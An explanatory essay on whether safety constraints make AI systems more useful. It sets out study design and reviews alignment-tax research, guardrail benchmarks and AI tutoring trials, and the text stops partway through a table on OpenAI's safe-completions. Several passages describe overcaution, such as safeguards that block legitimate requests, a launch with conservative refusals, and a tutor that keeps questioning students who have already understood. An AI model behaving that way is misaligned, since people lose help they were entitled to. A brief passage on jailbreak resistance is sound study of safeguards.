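# Do safety constraints make AI more useful? How field studies go wrong and what credible evidence requires

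## The claim and what it would take to test it

Many people who build, sell or study artificial intelligence hold that safer systems are also more useful. Developers make this claim about their own models, consultancies about whole companies, and academic researchers about particular mechanisms. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* credits a new method of safety training with gains in both safety and helpfulness. EY (2025) made the claim after a survey in which firms with closer oversight of their AI reported better business results. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reported in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that an AI agent completed at least as many tasks after they added hard-coded checks on its actions. Companies have a selfish reason to add safeguards if the claim is true. Otherwise, it helps to know who loses out from the safeguards and by how much.

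A safety constraint is anything developers or operators add to an AI system to prevent harm by limiting what the system does. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a poison, or a filter may strip card numbers out of its answers. A tutoring program may offer hints but withhold the solution, a coding agent may need a person's approval before deleting files, and a customer-service agent may be able to look up bookings but not issue refunds. A model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in the everyday sense, but that improvement is not a constraint because it doesn't limit what the model does.

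Usefulness here means the benefit people get from a system, measured by results such as work done, skills learned or health. High ratings and heavy use may accompany usefulness, but they are not the same as it. A field study is a study of people using a system in their own work, learning or care. An example would be a study of nurses on their own ward, rather than of volunteers working through invented patient records in a laboratory.

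### Three arms and three claims

A full test compares three groups, which researchers who run trials call arms. One group works without AI, one with unconstrained AI, and one with the same AI plus the constraint. Let Y stand for the result of interest, for example the number of tasks a person finishes in a week. Each person then has three potential outcomes: Y(N) with no AI, Y(U) with unconstrained AI and Y(C) with constrained AI. Only one of the three ever happens. Someone who spends the first week of March with the constrained assistant cannot also spend that week with the unconstrained one, so nobody can observe what the constraint did for that person. Researchers can estimate the average difference across many people, and that average is the constraint effect:

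E[Y(C) − Y(U)]

E is the average over the people in question, and the two systems must be identical except for the constraint.

"Safer AI is more useful" can mean three things. It can mean that C beats N: people do better with the constrained system than with no AI. That is a reason to buy the product, and it leaves open whether the constraint had any part in the benefit. It can also mean that C is no worse than U, so that the constraint costs its users nothing. Or it can mean that C beats U, in which case the constraint itself adds usefulness. Evidence for one of these claims often circulates as evidence for another, and simple arithmetic shows why that goes wrong:

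E[Y(C) − Y(N)] = E[Y(U) − Y(N)] + E[Y(C) − Y(U)]

The total benefit of a constrained system is the benefit of the AI plus the effect of the constraints. When the AI's benefit is large, the constraints can have a negative effect without anyone noticing. The table gives invented figures for tasks finished per week at two firms.

| | No AI (N) | Unconstrained (U) | Constrained (C) | C − N | C − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
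| Firm A | 20 | 26 | 24 | +4 | −2 |
| Firm B | 20 | 21 | 24 | +4 | +3 |

If each firm compares only its constrained system with no AI, both see a gain of four tasks and may conclude that the constraint helps. But the constraint removed a third of what the AI could have contributed at Firm A, while it accounts for three quarters of the gain at Firm B. However much data the firms collect on N and C, they can't distinguish these cases without also measuring output with the constraint switched off.

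The reverse also occurs. If unconstrained AI leaves people worse off than no AI, a constraint can undo part of the damage. C is then better than U but still worse than N, so the constraint is useful even though the product is not.

### How a constraint could help, and how it could hurt

The most direct way a constraint can make AI more useful is by preventing errors that someone would otherwise have to fix. If an agent cannot cancel the wrong booking, no employee has to restore it. A constraint can also make people more willing to delegate. A manager who knows that a purchasing agent cannot spend more than a set sum may hand over the whole job instead of checking each step or doing the work herself. Finally, a constraint can make people less dependent on AI, which matters most in education. A tutor that withholds finished answers may leave a student better able to solve the next problem alone,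 which is the mechanism at issue in a well-known tutoring experiment in Turkish high schools.

Constraints make AI less useful when they block legitimate requests, make people wait for approval, or add steps such as confirming, rephrasing or looking for the answer elsewhere. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an early commercial example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder, and competitors with fewer safeguards became more widely used. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

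One constraint can do all of this at once, so its net effect depends on how often each effect occurs and how large it is, which nobody can guess from first principles. Suppose that in every 1,000 requests a filter stops 10 real mistakes that would each have taken an hour to repair, and blocks 40 legitimate requests that each take ten minutes to redo. It saves 600 minutes and wastes 400, a net gain of 200. If the safeguard also includes a confirmation box that takes fifteen seconds on every request, it uses another 250 minutes, for a net loss of 50.

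### History: the alignment tax

Much of the technical literature started from the opposite expectation, that safety reduces performance. This loss is called the alignment tax, alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) used it for whatever a developer gives up by insisting on an AI that is trying to do what people want. The *alignment tax* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, described the best case as "No Tax", so its scale did not include the possibility of a gain.

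Measurements soon complicated this. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, steered models with a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations. Small models got worse at standard tests, while large ones performed about as well as before. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on people's judgements of its answers and saw its scores fall on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. They called this an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original training material back in. The people they hired to judge answers still strongly preferred the new model. The public tests were also a poor match for what customers wanted. Questions about a supplied text, the kind of task in SQuAD and DROP,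 made up 2.6% of the customer prompts the team categorised, while open-ended writing made up 45.6%.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then reported, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that training for helpfulness and harmlessness hurt small models but improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They called these improvements "alignment bonuses". A later forum essay, *the case for a negative alignment tax*, built on results like these and pointed out that GPT-4 is far more useful and far more aligned than the raw model it was trained from.

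That argument relies on a poor comparison between a raw language model and a trained assistant. A raw model continues text and has had no training in answering questions. As one commenter on the essay objected, the training that turns it into an assistant teaches it both to answer questions and to decline dangerous ones, so the gain from the first can outweigh a loss from the second. The right comparison is with a model that has all of the helpfulness training and none of the harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues trained models for helpfulness alone and reported a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, though it eased in the preference models as size increased. Leike similarly points out that the figures showing a preference for OpenAI's trained models don't account for content restrictions, which may further reduce a model's usefulness when it refuses legitimate uses.

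Researchers are still measuring the tax, with mixed results. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. On measures of this sort, *QA-LIGN* (2025) reported virtually no loss from its method and a gain of about 4% over an uncensored baseline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety went with larger losses of general ability. For agents that act through software tools, *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the results of every training recipe it tried fell near a straight line, with helpfulness decreasing as safety increased. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly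 concludes that researchers should measure safety and utility together and stop assuming that a loss is unavoidable. But these test scores don't measure the constraint effect, which is about what happens to people. A model can lose two points on a reasoning test without any user noticing, and a model that loses no points can still refuse a request that a user needed answered.

### What a fair comparison needs

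Suppose hospitals with tightly constrained AI get better results than hospitals with looser systems. Those that bought the constrained systems may also have more money, better technical staff and more careful managers, any of which could produce the better results. This is confounding, where a third factor affects both who has the constraints and how well they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that selection, simultaneous changes in an organisation or keener staff among adopters can produce the same pattern even when there is no causal effect.

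Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which system. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Randomisation doesn't prevent problems that arise after people are assigned. For example, people in the no-AI group may use a chatbot on their own phones, or the vendor may update the model halfway through the study.

Chance still leaves some difference between groups, and a confidence interval shows how much uncertainty that creates. Ouyang and colleagues reported that judges preferred their largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points, which is a 95% interval from 82% to 88%. If researchers repeated such a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true figure. A study that estimates a constraint's effect at −2 tasks a week, with an interval from −5 to +1, has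 not established whether the constraint does harm, because the data are compatible with both a loss of five tasks and a gain of one.

Studies measure different things, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's results spread around the average. If weekly output at Firm A has a standard deviation of 8 tasks, a loss of 2 tasks is an effect of −0.25 standard deviations. That would move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 40th if output follows a bell curve. But the converted effect depends on how much workers differ from one another, so the same loss would be −0.5 in a group with a standard deviation of 4 tasks.

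The last idea is intention to treat, which means analysing people in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they went on to use the system. Suppose that at Firm A three quarters of the constrained group stay with the assistant and finish 26 tasks each, while a quarter give up in frustration and, having lost time, finish 18. The group's average is 24, two below the unconstrained group's. An analyst who drops those who gave up gets 26, the same as the unconstrained group, and misses the reduction in output that intention to treat would show. The drawback of intention to treat is that when few people in either group use the AI, the measured difference shrinks towards zero, and a real benefit or harm becomes hard to see.

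### Why benchmarks do not settle it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Its advantage over most field studies is that researchers can run the same system on the same tasks with the constraint on and then off, without changing anything else. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this with symbolic guardrails, which are rules in ordinary program code that block forbidden actions. For example, before an airline's AI agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer making the request.

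The study tested agents built on two OpenAI models on 50 airline-service tasks, 100 tasks for an in-car voice assistant and 300 tasks with electronic medical records. Without the guardrails, the agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 52% of these tasks, even though their instructions included the rules. With the guardrails, violations fell to zero by construction, and the share of tasks completed on the first attempt rose in every case.

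| Test tasks | Model | Guardrails off | Guardrails on | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Airline service | GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.72 | below 0.01 |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | below 0.01 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the guardrails made no difference. The airline results are weak by that standard, and the GPT-5 gain was only one extra success in 50 tasks. The in-car result is the cleanest because the guardrails there required no change to the inputs of the agent's tools. The medical result depends on which unconstrained agent is used for comparison. The gain was 8 points over an agent with the same eight tools. Over an agent with the benchmark's original, more generic tools, which scored 0.64, the gain was 3 points and could easily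 be chance.

After reading the agents' records, Hong and colleagues attribute the gain to the error messages that blocked actions return. Each message gives the reason for the block, so the agent can try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result. This is the error-prevention mechanism, and it is evidence that a constraint need not make an agent less competent. Part of the gain may also come from how the tasks define success. Some of the airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable flight, and code that blocks the refund brings the agent closer to the outcome the test counts as correct.

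The customers, however, were simulated by language models. The experiment has a C arm and a U arm, and its Y is the agent's score. It does not measure how much time real passengers lose when a request is wrongly blocked, whether they give up and call the airline, or whether they come to trust the agent enough to give it larger tasks later.

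## Studies that never switch the constraint off

Field studies usually have the opposite weakness to benchmarks. Real people use the system, but everyone who gets the AI gets it with the constraint on. The comparison group either has no AI or is last year's class. Such a study measures C − N, but readers credit the constraint with the whole benefit.

Researchers have good reasons to run studies this way. A head teacher deciding whether to buy a tutoring program wants to know whether pupils do better with it than without it, and the vendor may sell only one version. An ethics committee may object to a study that removes a safeguard from children.

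Many of the clearest examples come from education, where AI tutors that hold back answers are now a mass-market product. Google's Gemini assistant, for example, has a Guided Learning mode that asks students step-by-step questions instead of giving them the final answer. In November 2026, Google announced that it was bringing this mode to every Google Classroom worldwide (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*).

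### An experiment with all three arms

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which reports the tutoring experiment in Turkey, did include an unconstrained arm. In the autumn term of 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty maths classes at one large high school took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, then pupils worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

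The arms differed only in the practice period. Control classes used their notes and textbooks, while the other classes also had laptops with a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of these classes had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had GPT Tutor, whose safeguards included an instruction to give hints and withhold the full solution. The researchers assigned whole classes to the arms, and the school fills its ordinary classes at random, so which program a pupil got was a matter of chance.

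During practice, pupils using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, GPT Base pupils scored 17% worse than the control group, while GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same. The team's 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the marks behind these percentages. The table converts those marks to a scale of 0 to 100 and adds each estimated effect to the control group's average.

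| | No AI (N) | GPT Base (U) | GPT Tutor (C) | U − N | C − N | C − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 | +13.7 | +36.1 | +22.4 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 | −5.4 | −0.4 | +5.0 |

The 48% and the 17% both compare unconstrained AI with no AI, so neither is evidence about a constraint, though the 17% does show that there was some harm for one to prevent. The 127% supports the claim that C beats N, but only for work that pupils do with the tutor. A school mainly wants its pupils to learn, and on that measure C − N is −0.4 marks, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +2. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against reading the 127% as a gain in what pupils can do unaided. Pupils with GPT Tutor made that mistake, believing they had done significantly better on the exam.

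Only the last column can provide evidence that C beats U. GPT Tutor pupils scored 5 marks (0.18 standard deviations) higher on the exam than GPT Base pupils. The paper's main table compares each program with the control group and gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two programs.

If Bastani and colleagues had compared GPT Tutor only with textbooks, they would have found no effect on the exam, and a school might have concluded that the safeguards were worthless.

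### What else was in the prompt

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base by more than a constraint, so the 5 marks are not the effect of the constraint alone. The working paper prints the instructions behind both programs for one problem, which asks for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base received the problem and was asked to tutor the student through it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor received a list of constraints: never give the full solution, ask to see the student's work before helping, start with as little information as possible, and stay on the topic.

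GPT Tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. It included an opening question to ask about the slopes of parallel lines and a warning that students might take the slope to be 2 when it is 2/3. Teachers had written solutions and notes of this kind for every practice problem.

Without that help, GPT-4 was often wrong. The researchers sent GPT Base the message its pupils used most often, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and the reply was correct only 51% of the time. The other group's tutor had the correct answers and withheld them, so the two tutors differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers freely.

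This is a bundled change, in which a constraint is introduced together with other changes, so their effects cannot be told apart. The solutions and teachers' notes are not part of the constraint because they do not limit what the AI does. A developer could also give them to a tutor that hands out every answer.

Bastani and colleagues credit the teachers' input for the gap in practice scores between the two programs. They argue that withholding answers made the difference on the exam, because pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. Its users mostly just asked for the answer. Where GPT Base made more logical errors on a practice problem, pupils did worse on that problem but not measurably worse on the matching exam question, so the wrong answers don't seem to have misled them later.

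The same analysis estimates how each program performs on problems that GPT Base never gets wrong. On those problems, the practice gain is 36 marks with GPT Base and 34 with GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's large advantage in practice disappears when GPT Base is reliable, so it probably came from the correct solutions. On the matching exam questions, the estimates are −3.5 marks for GPT Base and +2.9 for GPT Tutor. That gap of about 6 marks fits the crutch explanation, although neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The teachers' notes could also explain the gap, because a good hint about a common mistake may teach something whether or not the tutor withholds the solution.

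Later papers often don't mention the solutions. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes GPT Tutor as a version "prompted to give hints rather than answers" that largely removed the harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also mentions only the hints, but it treats the result as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the design of the interaction can reduce the harm. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found in their review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, that tools with pedagogical guardrails "show more promise" than general-purpose tools. That comparison has the same weakness wherever the tools with guardrails also come with better material.

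### How to separate the parts

A study can fix this by varying the constraint and the information independently, which takes four versions of the tutor: one with neither, one with only the constraint, one with only the teachers' solutions and notes, and one with both. The Turkish experiment tested only the first and last. The table gives invented exam marks for three situations, each of which would have produced the result in Turkey.

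| What is really going on | Neither (GPT Base) | Constraint only | Notes only | Both (GPT Tutor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The constraint does the work | 27 | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| The notes do the work | 27 | 27 | 32 | 32 |
| The constraint helps only with notes | 27 | 25 | 28 | 32 |

If the notes alone produce the benefit, a school could drop the constraint and lose nothing. If the constraint helps only when the tutor has notes, it raises pupils' marks by 4 with notes and lowers their marks by 2 without them, perhaps because hints from a model that can't solve the problem don't help pupils solve it. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on whether the other is present.

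To write this down, let Y(c, k) be the average mark, where c is 1 if the constraint is on and k is 1 if the tutor has the notes. Then

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

In the interaction example, the total difference of 5 marks can be split in two ways. Starting from an unconstrained tutor without the notes, adding the notes raises marks by 1, and then adding the constraint raises them by 4. Adding the constraint first lowers marks by 2, and then adding the notes raises them by 7. The constraint has no single effect here because its effect depends on whether the tutor already has the notes. A school should look at the effect in the tutor it would otherwise use.

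A trial of four versions estimates the average effect of the constraint as precisely as a two-arm trial with the same total number of pupils, because every pupil contributes to both comparisons. The standard error of an interaction is twice as large, so detecting one takes about four times as many pupils as detecting an average effect of the same size. A school that also wants to measure C − N needs a fifth group without AI.

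Schools can accommodate designs like this. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee that crossed whether pupils had AI support with whether they had to master material before moving on. But the AI tutor was always built to avoid giving direct answers, so the experiment did not vary that constraint.

One trial at the Technical University of Munich had constrained, unconstrained and control arms, and its result differs from the Turkish one. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, reports that 452 programming students did a 90-minute Java exercise with a guided tutor called Iris, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or in a control group. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but a supervised test without AI showed that neither had learned more than the control group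 (−0.07 standard deviations for Iris and −0.01 for ChatGPT). Unrestricted AI did no visible damage in this short exercise, so the constraint had little to prevent. Iris and ChatGPT are also separate products, so this comparison, too, bundles the constraint with other differences.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI, an organisation that promotes technology for the children who are learning least, tested Guided Learning in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the results. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 maths classrooms at 12 government-supported schools. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The other half continued with standard teaching.

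The Guided Learning classrooms finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile. This is good evidence that C beat N, but the estimate is somewhat fragile. The Guided Learning classrooms started slightly behind, and without an adjustment for starting scores the gain is 0.216 and the interval includes zero. The average also combines a gain of about 0.35 in grade 8 with a loss of 0.08 in grade 7, which had only 16 of the classrooms. Both grades used Gemini with the same constraint, so something else must account for the difference.

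No classroom used ordinary Gemini, because the researchers locked every student account to Guided Learning. The Guided Learning classrooms also got a new kind of lesson. Teachers set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, paired students at a shared device, and led a class discussion afterwards. Teachers in both arms had attended the same training, so training alone can't explain the gain, but the lesson format could. Google also replaced the study's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November, and a more capable model may teach better with or without a constraint.

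The researchers say they chose a fast, realistic trial because schools and governments are deciding about AI now, with very little evidence, and a short trial can give them an answer in time. They let the model update because any classroom would use the latest version. They expect such trials to complement slower research on lasting effects. They also write that the intervention "is not a technological fix" and that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. These are sound reasons for a ministry considering the whole package.

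Adding a third group of classrooms, with the same lessons and devices but ordinary Gemini, would have required more classrooms but no more time. The trial's standard error was 0.115 with 24 classrooms in each arm. If the constraint effect were 0.18 standard deviations, the size of the gap between the two programs in the Turkish exam, a trial with similar classrooms would need about 77 with Guided Learning and 77 with ordinary Gemini to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

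Google's public account of the trial goes further than the technical report. Ghahramani (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, explains that Guided Learning puts building understanding ahead of giving direct answers, and says the data "suggests this approach is working". He reports that 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2% contained direct solutions. Those figures show that the constraint operated as intended. To show that it raised scores, Google would need a comparison group of students whose version of Gemini gave solutions freely. Google Cloud's product page stays closer to the evidence when it describes Guided Learning as "shown to boost learning outcomes", although the whole package, including the lessons, produced the gain.

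### Human review of every message

A human approval step is also a constraint, and a trial in five UK secondary schools applied one to every message from an AI tutor. Google ran the trial with Eedi, an online maths platform, and reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial included 165 students aged 13 to 15. When students in the control group got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a hint that Eedi had written in advance. Students in the tutoring group entered a chat instead. Each chat session was randomly assigned either to a human tutor who wrote the messages or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, which drafted them for a human tutor. The tutor could approve, edit or replace each draft, and sent a message only when satisfied with it.

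| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Reviewed LearnLM clearly beat the hints. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors in the next unit is less certain, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The true lead may be larger, because tutors said they picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, and they may have used them in their own sessions.

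Nobody received LearnLM's drafts without review, so the trial cannot show what the review contributed. The tutors who reviewed them sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they later rechecked the drafts they had changed, they found no harmful content and only five factual errors, which suggests that the review had few harms to prevent.

Most of the 926 changes served other purposes, and the most common, at 44.3%, was to adjust the pace. LearnLM had instructions to lead students to the answer through questions instead of giving it, and it sometimes kept asking after a student had understood or lost patience. The reviewers were often loosening that constraint while they applied another. If their changes kept frustrated students working, the review made the tutor more useful. Eedi presented the result as "a human-in-the-loop AI collaboration that measurably boosts student learning",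 which gives the reviewers part of the credit, but the trial can't confirm that they contributed to the gain.

The researchers chose full supervision because of the risks of AI in education, such as false information and weaker critical thinking. They found so few errors that a later trial could more easily justify sending drafts straight to students in a random share of sessions, with a tutor watching and stepping in only to stop something wrong or harmful. The difference in learning between those sessions and the fully reviewed ones would be the effect of the approval step.

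### Comparing this year's class with last year's

Comparing successive classes is the weakest design, because it lacks even a no-AI group from the same year. Tejada-Simón (2026) used it to study pharmacy students at the University of Houston in *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*. She built AI tutors that answered only from course materials. In first-year biochemistry, the average on the exam the tutor covered rose from 74.0% in 2023, before the tutor existed, to 81.4% in 2024 and 83.6% in 2025. The paper concludes that AI "deliberately constrained to instructor-verified content" can approximate one-to-one tutoring at scale.

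A rise from one year to the next combines the benefit of the tutor with everything else that changed:

C(2024) − N(2023) = [C(2024) − N(2024)] + [N(2024) − N(2023)]

The study's non-users provide a rough estimate of how much scores would have changed without the tutor. In 2024, 16 students who had not used it averaged 79.3% on the relevant questions, 5.3 points above the 2023 class. The 16 confirmed users averaged 85%. Their 5.7-point lead was not statistically significant, and since students chose whether to use the tutor, the users may have been more motivated. Even if the tutor had caused the whole lead and every student had used it, it would explain only 5.7 points of the class's 7.4-point rise. If only the 16 confirmed users had used it, the tutor would have raised the average of the 119-student class by less than one point.

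Tejada-Simón acknowledges most of this, noting that lectures may have improved, that the tutors moved from ChatGPT to another platform, and that the underlying models got better. She also has only one baseline year, because she excluded earlier classes that the pandemic had disrupted. If the 2023 class happened to be weak, scores would have risen anyway. In third-year neurology, the average fell from 88.2% in 2023 to 86.3% in 2024, with no AI in either year. In 2025, with the tutor in use, it was 86.1%.

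The flat neurology grades could also lead someone to underrate a constraint. The third-year tutors had what Tejada-Simón calls a "clinical fence": they explained how diseases and drugs work, but referred questions about doses or the treatment of particular patients to clinical staff. She thinks the fence probably made the tutors less valuable to students who mainly wanted help with patient cases. It may also have kept wrong advice away from them. The grades cannot show whether the fence helped or hurt overall, because students used the neurology tutor for only 90 sessions and no class had a tutor without the fence.

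A lecturer could give a randomly chosen half of a class a tutor without the fence. That may not have been possible at Houston, because the clinical staff were uneasy about AI and had asked for strict limits. If they would have refused any tutor without a fence, the realistic alternative was no tutor, and any benefit the tutor brought should be credited to the fence. A comparison of C with U would not measure that benefit.

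## Stronger models and better-run organisations

A researcher who cannot switch a constraint off can instead compare models or companies that already differ in how constrained they are. This provides a comparison group, but the groups also differ in other ways, some of which affect usefulness.

A more capable model can write a better contract, and it may also be better at following a long safety policy or noticing that an innocent-looking question is part of a plan to break into someone's account. Similarly, good management can bring a company both better safeguards and better results, as with the hospitals that bought tightly constrained AI. Capability and good management are common causes of safety and usefulness, so they can make both rise together even if constraints don't help users.

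### The size of the bias

Suppose usefulness Y depends on a constraint S, which is 1 if a firm has it and 0 if not, and on a hidden quality Q, such as good management:

Y = a + βS + γQ + noise

Here β is the constraint effect and γ is the effect of the hidden quality on usefulness. If the noise is unrelated to S and Q, a researcher who compares firms with and without the constraint, and ignores Q, will on average find a difference of

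β + γδ

where δ is the average Q of the constrained firms minus that of the unconstrained firms. The second term, γδ, is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if Q has no effect on usefulness or if both groups have the same average Q. Surveying more firms does not reduce it.

In an invented sample of 200 firms, half require staff to approve an AI assistant's actions. Approval takes time and reduces each worker's output by 2 tasks a week, so β = −2. Workers at well-run firms finish 10 more tasks a week than workers at badly run ones, so γ = 10. Of the 100 firms that require approval, 80 are well run, compared with 30 of the 100 that don't, so δ = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

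| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | Average of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With approval step | 28 tasks (80 firms) | 18 tasks (20 firms) | 26 tasks |
| Without approval step | 30 tasks (30 firms) | 20 tasks (70 firms) | 23 tasks |

The approval step lowers output at both kinds of firm, yet firms that have it finish 3 more tasks on average than firms without it. The bias is 10 × 0.5 = +5, so a true effect of −2 appears as +3.

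The bias can also hide a benefit. If badly run firms were the ones adding approval steps, perhaps after an accident, δ would be negative. If the two groups' shares of well-run firms were swapped, an approval step that really added 2 tasks would seem to remove 3.

### Whether safer models are more capable

Researchers can measure a model's capability, so they can check whether more capable models are also safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined chat models' scores on a dozen general tests into a single capability score and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests everyday moral judgement. (A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree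 exactly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.) The team uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The pattern was different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Resistance to them correlated negatively with capability (−0.28 to −0.43), so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to trick. Jailbreak resistance is closer to a safety constraint than moral knowledge is, because it depends on what the model declines to do.

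Tests on newer models disagree about whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents better at following instructions generally operated computers more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship between capability and safety, with a correlation of about 0.10. In *ELBench* (2026), which covers nine models for use in education, safety had a correlation of −0.35 with general capability and −0.83 with performance on basic education tasks. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, found that moving to a stronger model within the Claude or Gemini family greatly improved capability but improved safety little or not at all. A comparison across models may therefore be biased for or against the safer ones, depending on which models and which kind of safety it covers.

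In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether safer models are more useful at a given level of capability. They ran safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and measured how often 20 of them completed simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Models that scored better on two knowledge tests completed more tasks (correlation 0.60). After adjusting for knowledge, the team found no clear link between task completion and any of three safety benchmarks (estimates from −0.23 to +0.19). But with so few models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

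The same project shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Among seven models, those that avoided harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the model with the best score on it had the second-lowest score of the 18 on graduate-level science questions.

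### OpenAI's two comparisons

OpenAI's paper on safe-completions is a laboratory evaluation, not a field study, but it shows both the problem with comparing different models and part of the remedy. OpenAI had trained earlier models, including o3, either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. With safe-completions, which it introduced in GPT-5, the model gives as much help as the safety policy allows. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns a reward of

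r = h × s

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The older model gives the figures. GPT-5 withholds them and offers a checklist of questions for the manufacturer.

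OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. The two differ in architecture, training data and overall capability. OpenAI also compared two models it had trained in the same way except for the safety method, one with refusals and the other with safe-completions. Human reviewers then judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

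| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Controlled: refusals | Controlled: safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 85% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.46 | 2.59 | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 32% | 56% | 30% | 53% |

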